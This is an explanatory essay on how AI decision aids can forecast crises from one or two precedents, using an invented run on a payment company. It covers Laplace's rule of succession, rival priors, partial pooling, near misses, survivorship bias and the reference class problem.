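# How AI decision aids should reason from one or two historical precedents

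## What is the problem with advising from one or two past crises?

Reasoning from precedent means using past episodes as evidence about a present case. Insurers and weather forecasters do this with thousands of cases, but a government facing a financial panic or a military standoff may know of only one or two similar episodes and still have to decide. Officials in that position can increasingly ask an AI system for advice. The system can write an equally confident answer from two cases or two thousand, and the official reading it may be unable to tell how many cases it is based on.

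A decision aid is a system that gives a person forecasts, comparisons or options but leaves the decision to that person. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024), a review of military systems, similarly separates decision support, where a human uses an AI system to make a decision, from physical control, such as guiding a missile in its last seconds of flight. It divides decision support into awareness (where are the enemy's ships?), planning (how could supplies get through?) and prediction (is a war coming?). Advice from precedent is mostly prediction, and the review calls for extra scrutiny of any prediction that is not based on well-understood physical laws and directly applicable data.

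Many newer decision aids run on large language models, which developers train on enormous amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. Training on histories, news and official reports leaves traces of well-documented episodes in the model's parameters, which a question can bring out. Software can also search a collection of documents for passages that match the question and add them to the model's input, a technique known as retrieval. Neither method counts the cases. Journalists may have written ten thousand articles about one banking panic, and a search may return ten reports on the same one, so the amount of text about a kind of crisis is a poor guide to how many such crises there have been.

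### An invented example: the run on a payment company

In this invented case, a new kind of payment company holds its customers' money in an app and promises to repay it on demand. A rumor of losses sets off a run, in which each withdrawal gives the remaining customers more reason to withdraw, because the company cannot pay everyone at once. Companies of this kind are so new that only two have had runs before, and both runs stopped only after the state guaranteed customers' balances. A guarantee would put public money at risk and might encourage the next company to be careless. The finance minister asks a decision aid whether this run will stop without one.

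An AI aid that tells the minister the run won't stop on its own, because runs on these companies stop only when the state steps in, has turned two events into a rule. The answer is consistent with the record, but the minister may know nothing about either event and hears only the rule.

### Three things a precedent can support

People use precedents to support claims about whether something can happen, how it happens, and how often it happens. One or two past crises are strong evidence for some of these claims and very weak evidence for others.

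One well-documented case is enough to show that something is possible. The earlier runs show that customers of a payment company can panic and that a guarantee can calm them. But the minister wants to know whether a run can stop without a guarantee, and neither of the earlier runs did. Two cases are far too few to show that it is impossible.

A single case can be very informative about how a run unfolds if somebody recorded details such as who withdrew first, how much cash the company had on hand, and whether withdrawals were already slowing in the hours before the state acted. Whether they were slowing is especially important here because the state stepped in both times, so nobody saw what the customers would have done otherwise. If withdrawals had nearly stopped by then, the run may have been about to end even without the guarantee. For this purpose, two runs with hourly figures could be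 more useful than twenty with only a date and an outcome. Even so, one episode rarely shows which of its details were causes and which were incidental.

Two earlier runs are very weak evidence of how often such runs stop unaided. Suppose the minister's staff assume that neither would have stopped without help, which already goes further than the evidence. Even if half of all such runs would stop by themselves, and one run had no bearing on the next, two in a row would still need help one time in four. The record is therefore consistent with half of such runs stopping unaided and also with none doing so, and the minister should act quite differently in those two cases.

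Magnetic storms are a real case with the same structure. They begin when the Sun throws out a burst of charged particles that disturbs the Earth's magnetic field. Jeffrey Love, who advises the US Geological Survey on geomagnetic research, reviewed the record of past storms at a workshop reported in the National Academies' *Anticipating Rare Events of Major Significance* (2022). A storm in 1859 widely disrupted telegraph services, one in 1921 set off at least three fires in New York railway stations, and one in 1989 brought down the entire Hydro-Québec power system. These three cases are enough to show that storms can wreck electrical equipment.

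The 1989 storm also showed researchers how the damage happens. Where the rock underground conducts electricity badly, current flows through the power grid instead, entering and leaving through the ground connections at transformers, which engineers did not design to carry it. Love's team combined magnetic records with surveys of the ground's conductivity to reconstruct the electric fields of 1989. The strong fields were in the upper Midwest and along the East Coast, and they matched the trouble that grid operators had reported. The team could then say where a worse storm would probably do the most harm. The researchers could learn this much from one storm because they also had physics and fresh measurements, whereas a minister trying to predict what frightened customers will do has nothing as reliable.

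Statistical models estimate that a storm like that of 1989 occurs about once every 44 years, and one like those of 1859 and 1921 about once every 500. Yet the storms of 1859 and 1921 came only 62 years apart. That could be bad luck, or the 500-year estimate could be badly wrong, and the record is too short to tell which. Love added that some of the underlying phenomena change over long periods, so old storms may not come from the same distribution as future ones. Past storms are an even worse guide to damage than to frequency, because the world of 1859 had telegraphs but no power grids. An earlier National Academies workshop estimated that a severe storm today could cost the United States $1 trillion to $2 trillion.

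### Thin precedent, no precedent and poor precedent

A reference class is the set of past cases a forecaster uses to estimate the chance of an outcome now. The base rate is how often the outcome occurred in that class. In the minister's case, if the class is "runs on payment companies of this kind", the base rate of stopping without a guarantee is zero out of two. Widening the class to all runs on financial firms will change both the number of cases and the base rate, even though nothing about the present run has changed.

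Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 percent of the days for which she gave a 70 percent chance of rain. Checking this takes many forecasts, but a finance minister may face only one run on a payment company in a career.

Even someone who knows a base rate exactly can't be sure how the next case will turn out. Probasco and colleagues give the example of a coin. After enough tosses, an observer can be nearly certain that the coin is fair and still have no idea how the next toss will land. The minister is worse off, because she can't predict the next crisis and, with only two past crises to go on, doesn't know much about the base rate either.

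Thin precedent is a record with so few comparable episodes that different reasonable assumptions lead to very different forecasts. In the invented case, one adviser might think of the payment company as a bank without deposit insurance and give the run one chance in twenty of stopping unaided. Another might think that the two earlier companies were unusually weak and put the chance at one in two. Both estimates fit the full record, so the record can't settle which is better. The precedent is thin because of this disagreement, more than because of the number of cases. For example, a few observations of a ballistic missile's path are enough to predict where it will land, because anyone who accepts the physics will get roughly the same answer.

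Having one or two precedents is in one respect more dangerous than having none, because it gives the adviser something to cite. If this were the first run ever on such a company, the adviser would have to argue from how runs work in general, or from other kinds of cases, and everyone would know it. SAPEA's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025), an evidence review by Europe's science academies for the European Commission, lists unprecedented crises, for which no training data exist, among the situations that call for something other than AI.

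A third problem arises when there are many precedents but they match the current case poorly. The minister's staff could collect several hundred runs on ordinary banks and calculate, to the nearest percentage point, the share that ended without state help. But the figure would describe institutions with different customers and different legal protection. Adding more bank runs would make it more precise but no more relevant. Probasco and colleagues give the example of a model trained to spot flooded buildings in aerial photographs of Houston, which would not necessarily do well in Germany or Russia, however many pictures of Houston it had seen.

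Danielsson (2025) notes in *AI and financial stability* that the financial system generates terabytes of data a day, but that the data is often badly measured and includes very little on the events that matter most, because crises come about once in 43 years. A central banker could therefore see only one crisis in a career, or none.

### Where governments turn to AI in a crisis

Armed forces have gone furthest in using AI decision aids. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command used Anthropic's language model Claude, through Palantir's Maven Smart System, to generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran. Picking targets differs from predicting how a crisis will end, but American plans go well beyond targets. In its January AI strategy, the US Department of War (2026) ordered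 a project called Agent Network to develop AI decision support for everything from campaign planning to strikes. The department also wants the newest models in service within 30 days of their public release. Agent Network, as officials describe it in the department's launch press release, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, is a decision aid that will give commanders clearly presented options "within seconds" and leave them in charge of every decision.

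Diplomats are adopting AI more slowly. Michigan Public's *Is AI the future of America's foreign policy?* (2025) described experiments at the US State Department and British work on using AI to plan negotiation scenarios, though one researcher in the field said that practical use was still at an early stage. The State Department has since adopted a strategy that includes AI agents for crisis response, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The clearest example of a machine that advises from precedent is a fictional one in the Belfer Center's *AI-Powered Diplomacy* (2025), which opens in July 2028 with a Chinese blockade of a Philippine supply ship. Within minutes, a State Department platform trained on decades of regional incidents produces risk assessments and response options. A secretary of state would want to know how many of those incidents resembled a blockade that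 could trigger a defense treaty.

Ulf Kristersson, then prime minister of Sweden, told a newspaper that he often asked chatbots for a second opinion (Min, 2025). One of his standard questions was "What have others done?" He was asking for precedents, and the chatbot's answer could be based on thirty countries' experience or on one country's.

Public evidence that governments already base crisis forecasts on a model's analysis of history is modest, and much of it consists of plans and experiments. SAPEA finds that officials increasingly use language models as a "co-pilot" on crisis decisions, but it describes the research on such uses as sparse.

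### Why fluent confidence is a particular risk

A human expert who knows of only two cases will often reveal this by hesitating or by naming them, but a language model can write equally fluent prose however few cases it draws on. Kane and Chaudhry worry that articulate recommendations, with precise coordinates and ranked targets, will lead operators to defer too much. They connect this with automation bias, people's well-documented tendency to follow a machine's advice. *Opportunities and challenges of AI-systems in political decision-making contexts* (Tretter, 2025) uses the Covid-19 pandemic as an example and lists "false illusions of certainty" among the main challenges of using AI to support political decisions.

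A crisis makes these problems worse, partly because officials' trust in AI comes from routine use. SAPEA distinguishes an emergency, which recurs regularly enough for professionals to prepare, from a crisis, in which people must respond to a severe threat under deep uncertainty. It finds that AI does best on frequent and similar hazards such as floods and wildfires. It also warns that models may be overconfident when conditions move away from their training data, as they tend to in a crisis. Danielsson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calls this wrong-way risk, because trust in AI grows with its performance in normal times while it has little information about rare and extreme events. An official who has had a year of good answers about routine payments has learned very little about how far to trust the same system during a run.

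Danielsson and Uthemann (2025) expect AI to speed up financial crises, even as it gives the authorities new tools, so the minister would also have less time to find out. Asking other institutions may not help much, because Danielsson thinks most of them, public and private, are likely to end up running the same few models. The finance ministry, the central bank and the company's own lenders could each ask about the run separately and get the same reading of the same two cases. The minister could easily mistake that for three independent opinions.

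## How much can one or two cases tell us about a probability?

The minister's staff have records of two runs on payment companies, and both ended with a state guarantee. Suppose again that neither run would have stopped without help. The simplest forecast is a bad one, because it takes the rate so far, 100 percent, and treats the third run as certain to need a guarantee too. A single run would have produced the same forecast. Statisticians have worked on better methods for about 250 years, and for this record those methods give probabilities from 0.60 to 0.94. The answers differ because each method makes different assumptions before anyone looks at the runs.

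### Laplace's rule of succession

The best-known method comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Let θ be the unknown share of such runs that need a guarantee. The forecaster starts from a prior, the probabilities she assigns to the values of θ before counting the evidence. Laplace used a uniform prior, in which every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. If runs don't influence one another, the chance of a particular series of n runs in which s needed a guarantee is θˢ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ˢ. By Bayes' theorem, her new probability for each value of θ is proportional to the prior times this chance. Because the prior is uniform, she only has to rescale the chance so that it totals 1 over all values of θ.

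The probability that the next run needs help is the average of θ under these new beliefs. With both integrals running from 0 to 1, that is

∫ θˢ⁺¹(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ˢ dθ ÷ ∫ θˢ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ˢ dθ = (s + 1)/(n + 2).

For two guarantees in two runs, the rule divides the integral of θ³, which is 1/4, by the integral of θ², which is 1/3. The result is 3/4, or a 75 percent chance that the third run needs a guarantee.

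The same beliefs also give a range for θ. After two runs that both needed help, the probability that θ lies below some value x is x³. Cutting off 2.5 percent at each end leaves a 95 percent interval from about 0.29 to 0.99. A minister who hears "75 percent" would probably not guess that the calculation is also consistent with seven runs in ten stopping without help.

The interval is wide because it is based on only two runs. The formula (s + 1)/(n + 2) adds two imaginary cases to the record, one that needed help and one that didn't, and then takes the plain frequency. With two real runs, half of the forecaster's data is imaginary, so the prior affects the estimate as much as the runs do. After twenty runs in a row that needed help, the imaginary cases would hardly matter. The estimate would be 0.95 and the interval would start at 0.84.

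People with firm opinions about runs start from much stronger priors than Laplace's. Suppose a skeptical adviser thinks that half of such runs need help, a pessimistic one thinks that 95 percent do, and each is as confident as if she had watched twenty of them. After seeing two runs that needed help, the skeptic moves from 50 percent to 55, and the pessimist stays at about 95. Both have updated correctly on all the available evidence, yet they disagree almost as much as before.

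### Rival priors

A flat prior, which spreads belief evenly over all probabilities, is still an assumption. A reader commenting on *Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that it treats probability as a special scale, when the forecaster could just as well have used odds. Belief spread evenly over probabilities is very uneven over odds. Half of it falls between 1 to 3 and 3 to 1, and only 2 percent falls on odds longer than 99 to 1 in either direction. A forecaster using Laplace's rule therefore starts out 98 percent sure that the outcome is neither almost certain nor almost impossible.

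The Jeffreys prior avoids this by giving the same answer on either scale. It puts more weight near 0 and 1, and is equivalent to adding half an imaginary case of each kind instead of a whole one. For the two runs, that gives 2.5/3, or 0.83. The objection is that consistency across scales is a mathematical virtue unrelated to payment companies.

Oddly, Laplace's rule also gives zero probability to a general law, like the claim that such runs always need a guarantee, however many past runs fit it. After n runs that all needed a guarantee, the chance that the next m will all need one too is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After two runs, the chance for the next three is one half, and it falls toward zero as m grows. Jeffreys complained that the rule's low confidence "does not correspond to my state of belief or anybody else's".

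*J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) reconstructs a remedy that the British scientist Haldane published in 1932. The forecaster gives a probability of one half to the law that every run needs help, and spreads the other half evenly over θ as Laplace did. Each run that needs help favors the law, because such a run is certain if the law is true. After two such runs, the law's probability is 3/4. If the law holds, the next run is sure to need help, and if it doesn't, Laplace's 3/4 applies. The forecast is therefore 3/4 + (1/4 × 3/4) = 15/16, or 0.94.

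After two runs, a minister's adviser who reasons this way is 75 percent confident that no run on such a company will ever stop by itself, mainly because she gave the idea even odds to begin with. Even odds may suit a conjecture in arithmetic, the example Wagenmakers and colleagues use. If she gives the idea one chance in ten instead, her forecast for the next run drops to 0.81. Jeffreys reserved some prior weight for "never" as well as for "always". *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008) treats the amount to reserve as the crucial question, and she can't settle it from two runs.

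Richard Price, who published Bayes' essay in 1763, would have counted one fewer case. He argued that the first observation of an event shows only that the event is possible, and that evidence of regularity starts with the second. On that view, the staff have one informative run, and Laplace's rule gives a probability of 2/3.

They could also change the list of outcomes. If a rival might buy the company, the run can end in three ways, and the usual extension of the rule adds an imaginary case for each. The chance of a guarantee is then 3/5.

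| What the forecaster assumes | Chance that the third run needs a guarantee |
|---|---|
| The raw frequency is the probability | 1.00 |
| Even odds on a law of "always" (Haldane) | 0.94 |
| The same weight, split between "always" and "never" | 0.90 |
| The Jeffreys prior | 0.83 |
| A uniform prior (Laplace) | 0.75 |
| A uniform prior, starting the count at the second run (Price) | 0.67 |
| A uniform prior over three possible endings | 0.60 |

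Every row uses the same two runs, but the chance of getting by without a guarantee, which is what the minister asked about, ranges from zero to two in five. An adviser might do better to report that range than to pick one row.

### One event in a hundred years

Many questions about crises concern how often they happen over a period of time, rather than in what fraction of trials. Suppose a country has had one banking panic in the past 100 years. The usual model is a Poisson process, in which events arrive independently at a constant average rate. Under this model, the 95 percent confidence interval for the rate runs from about 0.025 to 5.6 panics per century, or from one panic in roughly 4,000 years to one every 18 years. The limits are set so that there is a 2.5 percent chance of seeing at least one panic in a century at the lowest rate, and the same chance of seeing at most one at the highest.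 An adviser who calls a panic a "once-in-a-century event" has therefore picked one point from a range whose ends differ by a factor of more than 200.

Even this range is valid only if the rate never changed. If banking law or technology changed it halfway through the century, the record should be treated as two shorter records, one for each rate.

Laplace's rule can also give different answers for the same stretch of time, depending on how the time is divided into trials. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) illustrates this with a region that has gone ten years without an earthquake. A seismologist who treats the decade as one trial gets a 2/3 chance of another quiet decade. Her assistant treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 11/21, or about 52 percent. Their answers differ because their priors do. A flat prior on each year's chance of an earthquake implies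 that the first decade had only a one in eleven chance of being quiet, whereas the seismologist's prior gave it one in two.

Sevilla and Erdil replace the flat prior with one that doesn't depend on the unit of time. If S events occurred in T years, the chance of none in the next t years is (1 + t/T)⁻⁽ˢ⁺¹⁾. For one panic in 100 years, this gives about a 17 percent chance of another within ten years. But if the historian began the record at the panic because it was the earliest she knew of, the exponent should be −S, and the chance falls to 9 percent. A record that starts with a panic is bound to contain one, so that first panic shows only that panics are possible. How the starting date was chosen can therefore roughly halve the forecast, but a summary such as "one panic in the past century" omits this information.

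The paper acknowledges that its formula is too aggressive when there is good reason to think an event is very rare and the record is short, because the formula relies on an imaginary event, much like Laplace's rule. It also shows how quickly more data would help. With three great earthquakes on record in Chile, the formula gave a 62 percent chance of another before 2030, and Laplace's rule applied month by month gave 76 percent. With fourteen on record, the formula gave 56 percent and Laplace's rule applied year by year gave 60 percent.

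Insurers sometimes have to set a price for an event that has never happened. At the workshop that the National Academies reported, Markus Gesmann, who researches the reinsurance market, described a simple Bayesian estimate from the early days of commercial flight, before any mid-air collisions had occurred. It put the risk of one at about 14 percent a year. Between 1955 and 2015 there were 11 such collisions with more than 100 deaths, or about 18 per 100 years. The result is encouraging, but people are more likely to retell a forecast that came out well than one that didn't.

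Whatever formula they use, forecasters who want to estimate the probability of a rare event need some knowledge of the distribution's structure from outside the sample. The "missing mass" is the chance that the next observation will be something absent from the sample. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (Mossel and Ohannessian, 2019) proves that no method can estimate it to within a given percentage of its true value for every possible distribution.

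### Borrowing from related groups

The staff could bring in what they know about runs on other kinds of firm. Partial pooling estimates one group's rate by mixing its own few cases with those of related groups. The weight on the group's own average is

w = τ²/(τ² + σ²/n),

and the remaining 1 − w goes to the average of all the groups. Here τ² is the variance between groups, σ² is the variance among cases within a group, and n is the number of cases in the group of interest. If kinds of firm differ a lot, τ² is large and the group's own record counts for more. If runs on the same kind of firm turn out very differently from one another, σ² is large and two of them count for little.

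Suppose that an average of 60 percent of runs needed state help across banks, money market funds, brokers and similar firms, and that the rate varies between kinds of firm with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Then τ² is 0.2², or 0.04. A yes-or-no outcome that averages 60 percent has a total variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so σ² is 0.24 − 0.04 = 0.20. With two payment-company runs, w is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.10), or about 0.29. If both needed state help, the estimate is 0.29 × 1.00 + 0.71 × 0.60, or about 0.71. With twenty runs, w would be 0.80.

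Laplace's rule is the same calculation as partial pooling, but with an imaginary family of groups. Its flat prior has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 1/12, which gives σ² = 1/6. With two runs, the weight is one half and the estimate is again 0.75. Partial pooling improves on Laplace's rule by using an average and a spread from actual runs.

The staff also have to estimate the spread. If the standard deviation between groups is 10 points instead of 20, the pooled estimate is 0.63, and if it is 30 points, the estimate is 0.82. Suppose the staff have four groups whose rates have a standard deviation of 20 points. The textbook 95 percent interval for the true standard deviation starts at 11 points and extends past 49, the largest value possible for rates that average 60 percent. The pooled estimate could then be anywhere from 0.64 to 1.00. In practice the uncertainty would be greater, because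 this interval assumes that the staff know each group's rate exactly.

The calculation can also fail when there are few groups. A common way to estimate τ² is to take the observed scatter between groups and subtract what chance alone would produce. The result is often negative, and the software then reports zero. That makes w zero too, so a forecast about payment companies gives no weight to the two runs on payment companies. Putting a prior on τ prevents this, but it adds an assumption that can barely be tested with four groups.

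A more basic objection is that partial pooling assumes payment companies are comparable to the other firms in the family. Their customers can empty an account by phone at any hour, with no queue or closed branch. If that makes these runs harder to stop than bank runs, pulling the estimate toward the figure for banks makes it less accurate. Two cases are too few to show whether this is so, and somebody has to judge which kinds of firm are comparable.

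### When one case is enough

Norton, a philosopher of science, compares inferring the melting point of bismuth from a few samples with an inference of the same form about wax. A few measurements are enough for chemistry texts to report an element's melting point, but one piece of wax is a much weaker guide to the next because "wax" is a name for many different mixtures. In the pooling formula, σ² is close to zero for bismuth, so w is close to 1 even when n is 1.

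The philosopher Nelson Goodman called this kind of background belief an overhypothesis. In his example, somebody empties several bags of marbles from a stack and finds that each bag contains a single color, though the color differs from bag to bag. If she then draws one blue marble from a new bag in the stack, her belief about bags in general lets her be fairly sure that the rest are blue. Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007) turned the idea into a hierarchical Bayesian model, which learns about particular bags and about bags in general at the same time. Depending on the data, it can learn about bags in general faster than about particular bags. In *Hierarchical models*, a chapter of an online textbook, readers simulate such bags and see that samples vary much less within a bag than between bags.

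According to a University of Edinburgh lecture, how much you can learn from one marble drawn from a bag depends on how uniform in color you think the bag is. Two people can both give a 50 percent chance that the first marble will be blue, yet respond very differently when it is. One thinks that nearly every bag is a single color, and her prior counts as much as a tenth of an imaginary case, so she raises the chance of another blue marble to 95 percent. The other expects every bag to be an even mixture, and his prior counts as much as twenty imaginary cases, so he raises it only to 52 percent.

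The nineteenth-century mathematician Augustus De Morgan argued that a strong belief in uniform laws can make a single instance count for as much as many instances. But that belief has to come from something other than the instance itself. Wagenmakers and colleagues quote the Greek physician Galen, who observed that after seeing something once, nobody can tell whether it happens always, usually, half the time or rarely.

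One case can be enough to establish the parts of a crisis that follow from arithmetic, physics or the wording of a contract. If a payment company keeps a tenth of its customers' money in cash and the rest in bonds that take two days to sell, it will run short once customers withdraw more than a tenth within two days. An official who has watched that happen once doesn't need a second case to learn this. Similarly, the magnetic storm of 1989 drove currents through transformers, and the physics will be the same next time.

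Whether frightened people calm down probably varies from case to case, as the melting point of wax varies from sample to sample. The staff can check this by looking at how much outcomes vary within other kinds of firm. In the invented figures above, 0.20 of the total variance of 0.24 lies within groups, so knowing what kind of firm is in trouble does little to help predict how the run will end.

Unlike marbles, people also react to what happened before. The formulas so far all treat the cases as exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. But the third company's customers have seen the state repay the customers of two others. They may stay calm because they expect to be repaid too, or their company may have taken bigger risks because it expected the state to repay them.

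A forecaster can misread why two cases ended the same way. If the same finance ministry handled two earlier bank runs, and it guarantees deposits at the first sign of trouble, the matching outcomes are good evidence of how that ministry handles runs but poor evidence of how runs end in general.

### What the record leaves out

Every estimate so far also depends on the list of runs being complete. Suppose that five other payment companies each had a run that stopped by itself within an afternoon, and nobody outside the companies heard about it. The true record would then be two guarantees in seven runs, and Laplace's rule would give 0.33 instead of 0.75. Even one such missing run would lower the estimate to 0.60.

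Gesmann told the National Academies workshop that insurers have a problem because they hear about accidents but not about the times a policyholder narrowly avoided one. Storms are an exception, because insurers can recalculate the risk from updated storm tracks each time a hurricane narrowly misses. Devices that record how people drive have begun to provide similar data for cars.

Organizations often fail to learn from near misses even when they have records of them. *Airlines aren't learning enough from near misses, research says* (2016) describes a study of US airlines led by Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University. Madsen said that crews make at least one potentially hazardous error on 68 percent of commercial flights. In his team's data for 1990 to 2007, airlines improved after accidents and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses without a clear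 warning sign. *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) describes how organizations with little history can learn more from it by studying events that nearly happened.

A count of near misses depends on how they are defined. If every hazardous error on a flight qualifies, two flights in three are near misses and the category is useless for estimating the risk of a crash. Similarly, an analyst who wants payment companies to look safe can always add more bad days that they survived. It would help to set a definition before looking for cases, such as any day on which customers withdrew more than 5 percent of balances. Even then, a near miss may show that the company was robust, or that it was lucky and will do worse next time.

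Some researchers argue for a much larger correction when a disaster would leave nobody to record it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, claim that historical frequencies systematically understate such risks. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom make the related argument that any observers will find that their own species has survived so far, however dangerous the universe is. In one example from this debate, a supervolcano has a 50 percent chance of erupting in each period, and each eruption has a 90 percent chance of killing everyone. In a period that people survive, the chance that there was an eruption is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.50), or one in eleven. Survivors would therefore expect to find eruptions in their past at less than a fifth of the true rate.

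In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) accepts the arithmetic behind the undercount but argues against correcting for it. The survivors also know that life has lasted through many periods, which would be very unlikely if deadly eruptions were common. According to Thomas, this evidence for a low rate exactly cancels the undercount. If k eruptions occurred and each left a chance q of survival, the chance of surviving them all is qᵏ, whatever the underlying rate. So once the survivors have counted the eruptions, their survival is no further evidence about the rate.

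This seems right for a long record, and Thomas claims it only for long records, though he expects controversy over how much people may infer from their own existence. That question matters little for financial crises, since finance ministries survive them.

Ordinary survivorship bias matters much more, and Thomas doesn't dispute it. His example is a researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and notes that none has had a fatal heart attack. That is almost no evidence about the diet, because the researcher would have found some centenarians even if it were unhealthy. If he had picked the ten at random when they were young, and all of them had lived to 100, that would be strong evidence. So the minister should ask how her staff found their two runs. If they searched the archives for state rescues of payment companies, the count was bound to be two out of two. It would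 be informative if they had instead listed every such company at its launch and followed them all.

Even a complete list doesn't show whether the two runs would have ended without the guarantees. If withdrawals had almost stopped in one of them before the guarantee, the staff might count one run out of two as needing help, and Laplace's rule gives 0.50. If withdrawals had almost stopped in both, the rule gives 0.25, which is lower than any figure in the table of priors. But withdrawals may have slowed because customers had heard that a guarantee was coming, in which case the runs did need state help.

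## Which past episodes should count as comparable?

The two runs in the minister's file are the whole record only if her staff should count just runs on payment companies. They could also include runs on other firms that promise repayment on demand without deposit insurance, such as money market funds, or runs on any financial firm. Suppose they find 15 runs in the wider group and 200 in the widest, including the original two in each. These invented counts replace the earlier average of 60 percent. The rule of succession, which adds one imaginary case of each outcome, then gives very different forecasts depending on which group they use.

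| Class of past runs | Needed a guarantee | Chance that the next one does | 95 percent interval for the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment companies | 2 of 2 | 0.75 | 0.29 to 0.99 |
| Uninsured firms that repay on demand | 6 of 15 | 0.41 | 0.20 to 0.65 |
| Financial firms of any kind | 30 of 200 | 0.15 | 0.11 to 0.21 |

The broadest class has the narrowest interval, which lies entirely below the interval for payment companies. Each interval covers only the uncertainty about the rate within its own class. The uncertainty about which class to use is much larger here.

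### The reference class problem

The English logician John Venn described this difficulty in the nineteenth century. He asked how likely John Smith, a fifty-year-old Englishman with consumption (tuberculosis), was to live to 61. An insurer could look up how long Englishmen live, or men of fifty, or people with consumption, and get a different answer each time. Venn pointed out that anything has an indefinite number of properties, so it belongs to an indefinite number of classes. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach later named this the problem of the reference class and proposed using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist.

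Reichenbach's rule suits a life insurer, who can narrow the class several times and still have thousands of cases. The minister's forecast depends on how many cases are needed for reliable statistics, which the rule doesn't specify. The forecast is 0.41 if 15 runs are enough, and 0.15 if her staff insist on a hundred.

The rule also fails when two classes overlap and neither contains the other. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) illustrates this with an old puzzle about a rodeo. Of the 1,000 people who attended, only 10 paid. Nine of the 10 Boy Scouts paid, and so did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian Boy Scout there. The chance that he sneaked in is 99 percent if he is a typical spectator, 10 percent if he is a typical scout and 33 percent if he is a typical Canadian, and there are no other Canadian Boy Scouts to compare him with.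 (These counts actually imply that Alfred paid. Nine scouts and two Canadians paid, but only 10 people paid in total, so one of them must be both a scout and a Canadian. The puzzle would work if 20 people had paid.) Reichenbach's advice for overlapping classes was to gather more data on cases that belong to both, which a minister can't do in the middle of a run.

James Franklin, another philosopher, has proposed finding out which features matter and then using the cases that share all of them. House prices vary with the number of bathrooms but not with the owner's eye color, so a valuer can ignore eye color. But learning which features matter requires cases with different outcomes. Both payment companies had an app and needed help, so nobody can tell from those two runs whether the app made any difference.

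Philosophers used to treat the choice of reference class as a special problem for frequentists, who define probability as the frequency of an outcome in a class. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that every main interpretation of probability faces a version of it, including the view that probability is personal belief. If someone's beliefs only have to be consistent with each other, her probabilities are no guide to action, and if she tries to match them to the evidence, she has to decide which frequencies to match. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, makes a similar objection to the idea that doctors can avoid the problem by treating a patient's risk as a degree of belief.

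Hájek treats conditional probability as the basic notion. On this view, John Smith has one chance of reaching 61 given that he is a consumptive Englishman of fifty and another given some other description, but no unconditional chance. This removes the puzzle about which probability is the true one. Hájek concedes that it doesn't settle which one to act on, which is what the minister has to decide.

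### Does the problem disappear with enough forecasts?

Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, denies that there is a real problem. On this view, every probability is the output of a prediction method, in which a model turns a few chosen features of the situation into a number. When Angelina Jolie's doctors told her that she had an 87 percent risk of breast cancer, they had presumably based the figure on women with her genetic mutation. Other doctors could have used other features and reached a different figure, and neither would have been her "true" risk.

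Höltgen judges forecasts by their calibration, which he defines for any set of events that someone cares about. Forecasts are calibrated on a set if their probabilities add up to the number of events in it that happen. Different methods are calibrated on different sets, so a user can pick one that is calibrated on the set she cares about.

He shows why this is useful with the example of an umbrella. If carrying one on a dry day is a loss of 1 and getting wet is a loss of 3, a person should carry it whenever the chance of rain is above 25 percent. If the forecasts are calibrated at each level of probability, no other threshold would have given her a lower total loss over the year. She doesn't need to know which class of days the forecaster used.

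The minister is forecasting only one event, so a forecast of 0.75 can't equal the number of guarantees, which will be 0 or 1. Höltgen accepts that calibration is too much to hope for when someone makes only a few grave decisions, and suggests that more risk aversion may then be sensible. He adds that a method's good record is still some reason to trust its next forecast. But the record has to be long. By his formula, among samples of d past forecasts, the share whose average error is off by ε or more in a given direction is at most exp(−dε²/2). For an ε of 0.15, this limit is about 10 percent with 200 forecasts and 0.4 percent with 500. With two forecasts it is 98 percent, too high to give much assurance.

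A defender of Höltgen could reply that the relevant set is everything the decision aid forecasts, for every ministry that uses it. That set might be large enough, but good calibration on it could hide large errors. Suppose the aid gives each of ten payment-company runs a 75 percent chance of needing help, and four need it. It gives each of ten bank runs a 45 percent chance, and eight need it. The probabilities add up to 12, and 12 runs need help, so the aid is perfectly calibrated on the twenty runs taken together even though it is badly wrong about both kinds.

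Roth and Tolbert prove a more limited claim, that data can settle disagreements between models that make many predictions. Suppose two models of hospital readmission both match the actual rates in every group of patients checked so far, but often give the same patient different risks. An analyst can divide the patients whose two predictions clearly differ into those given a higher risk by model A and those given a higher risk by model B, then take the larger group. The models' average forecasts for that group differ, so at least one model must be wrong about how many of those patients return. Correcting that model lowers its Brier score, the average squared gap between its predicted probabilities and the outcomes (coded 1 or 0). The analyst then repeats the procedure. Since the score can't fall below zero, the corrections eventually end, and by then the models almost agree. In Roth and Tolbert's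 example, getting the models to within 5 percentage points of each other on 95 percent of patients takes up to 34,000 cases.

Two decision aids that give the minister probabilities of 0.75 and 0.15 disagree about a single bank run, and she will learn its outcome too late for it to help her. Roth and Tolbert say their method can't solve the problem for a single prediction. Höltgen seems right about rain and insurance, but to choose the set of events on which she wants calibrated forecasts, the minister has to decide whether bank runs belong in it. She therefore still faces the original question of which past episodes are comparable.

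### Closeness against number

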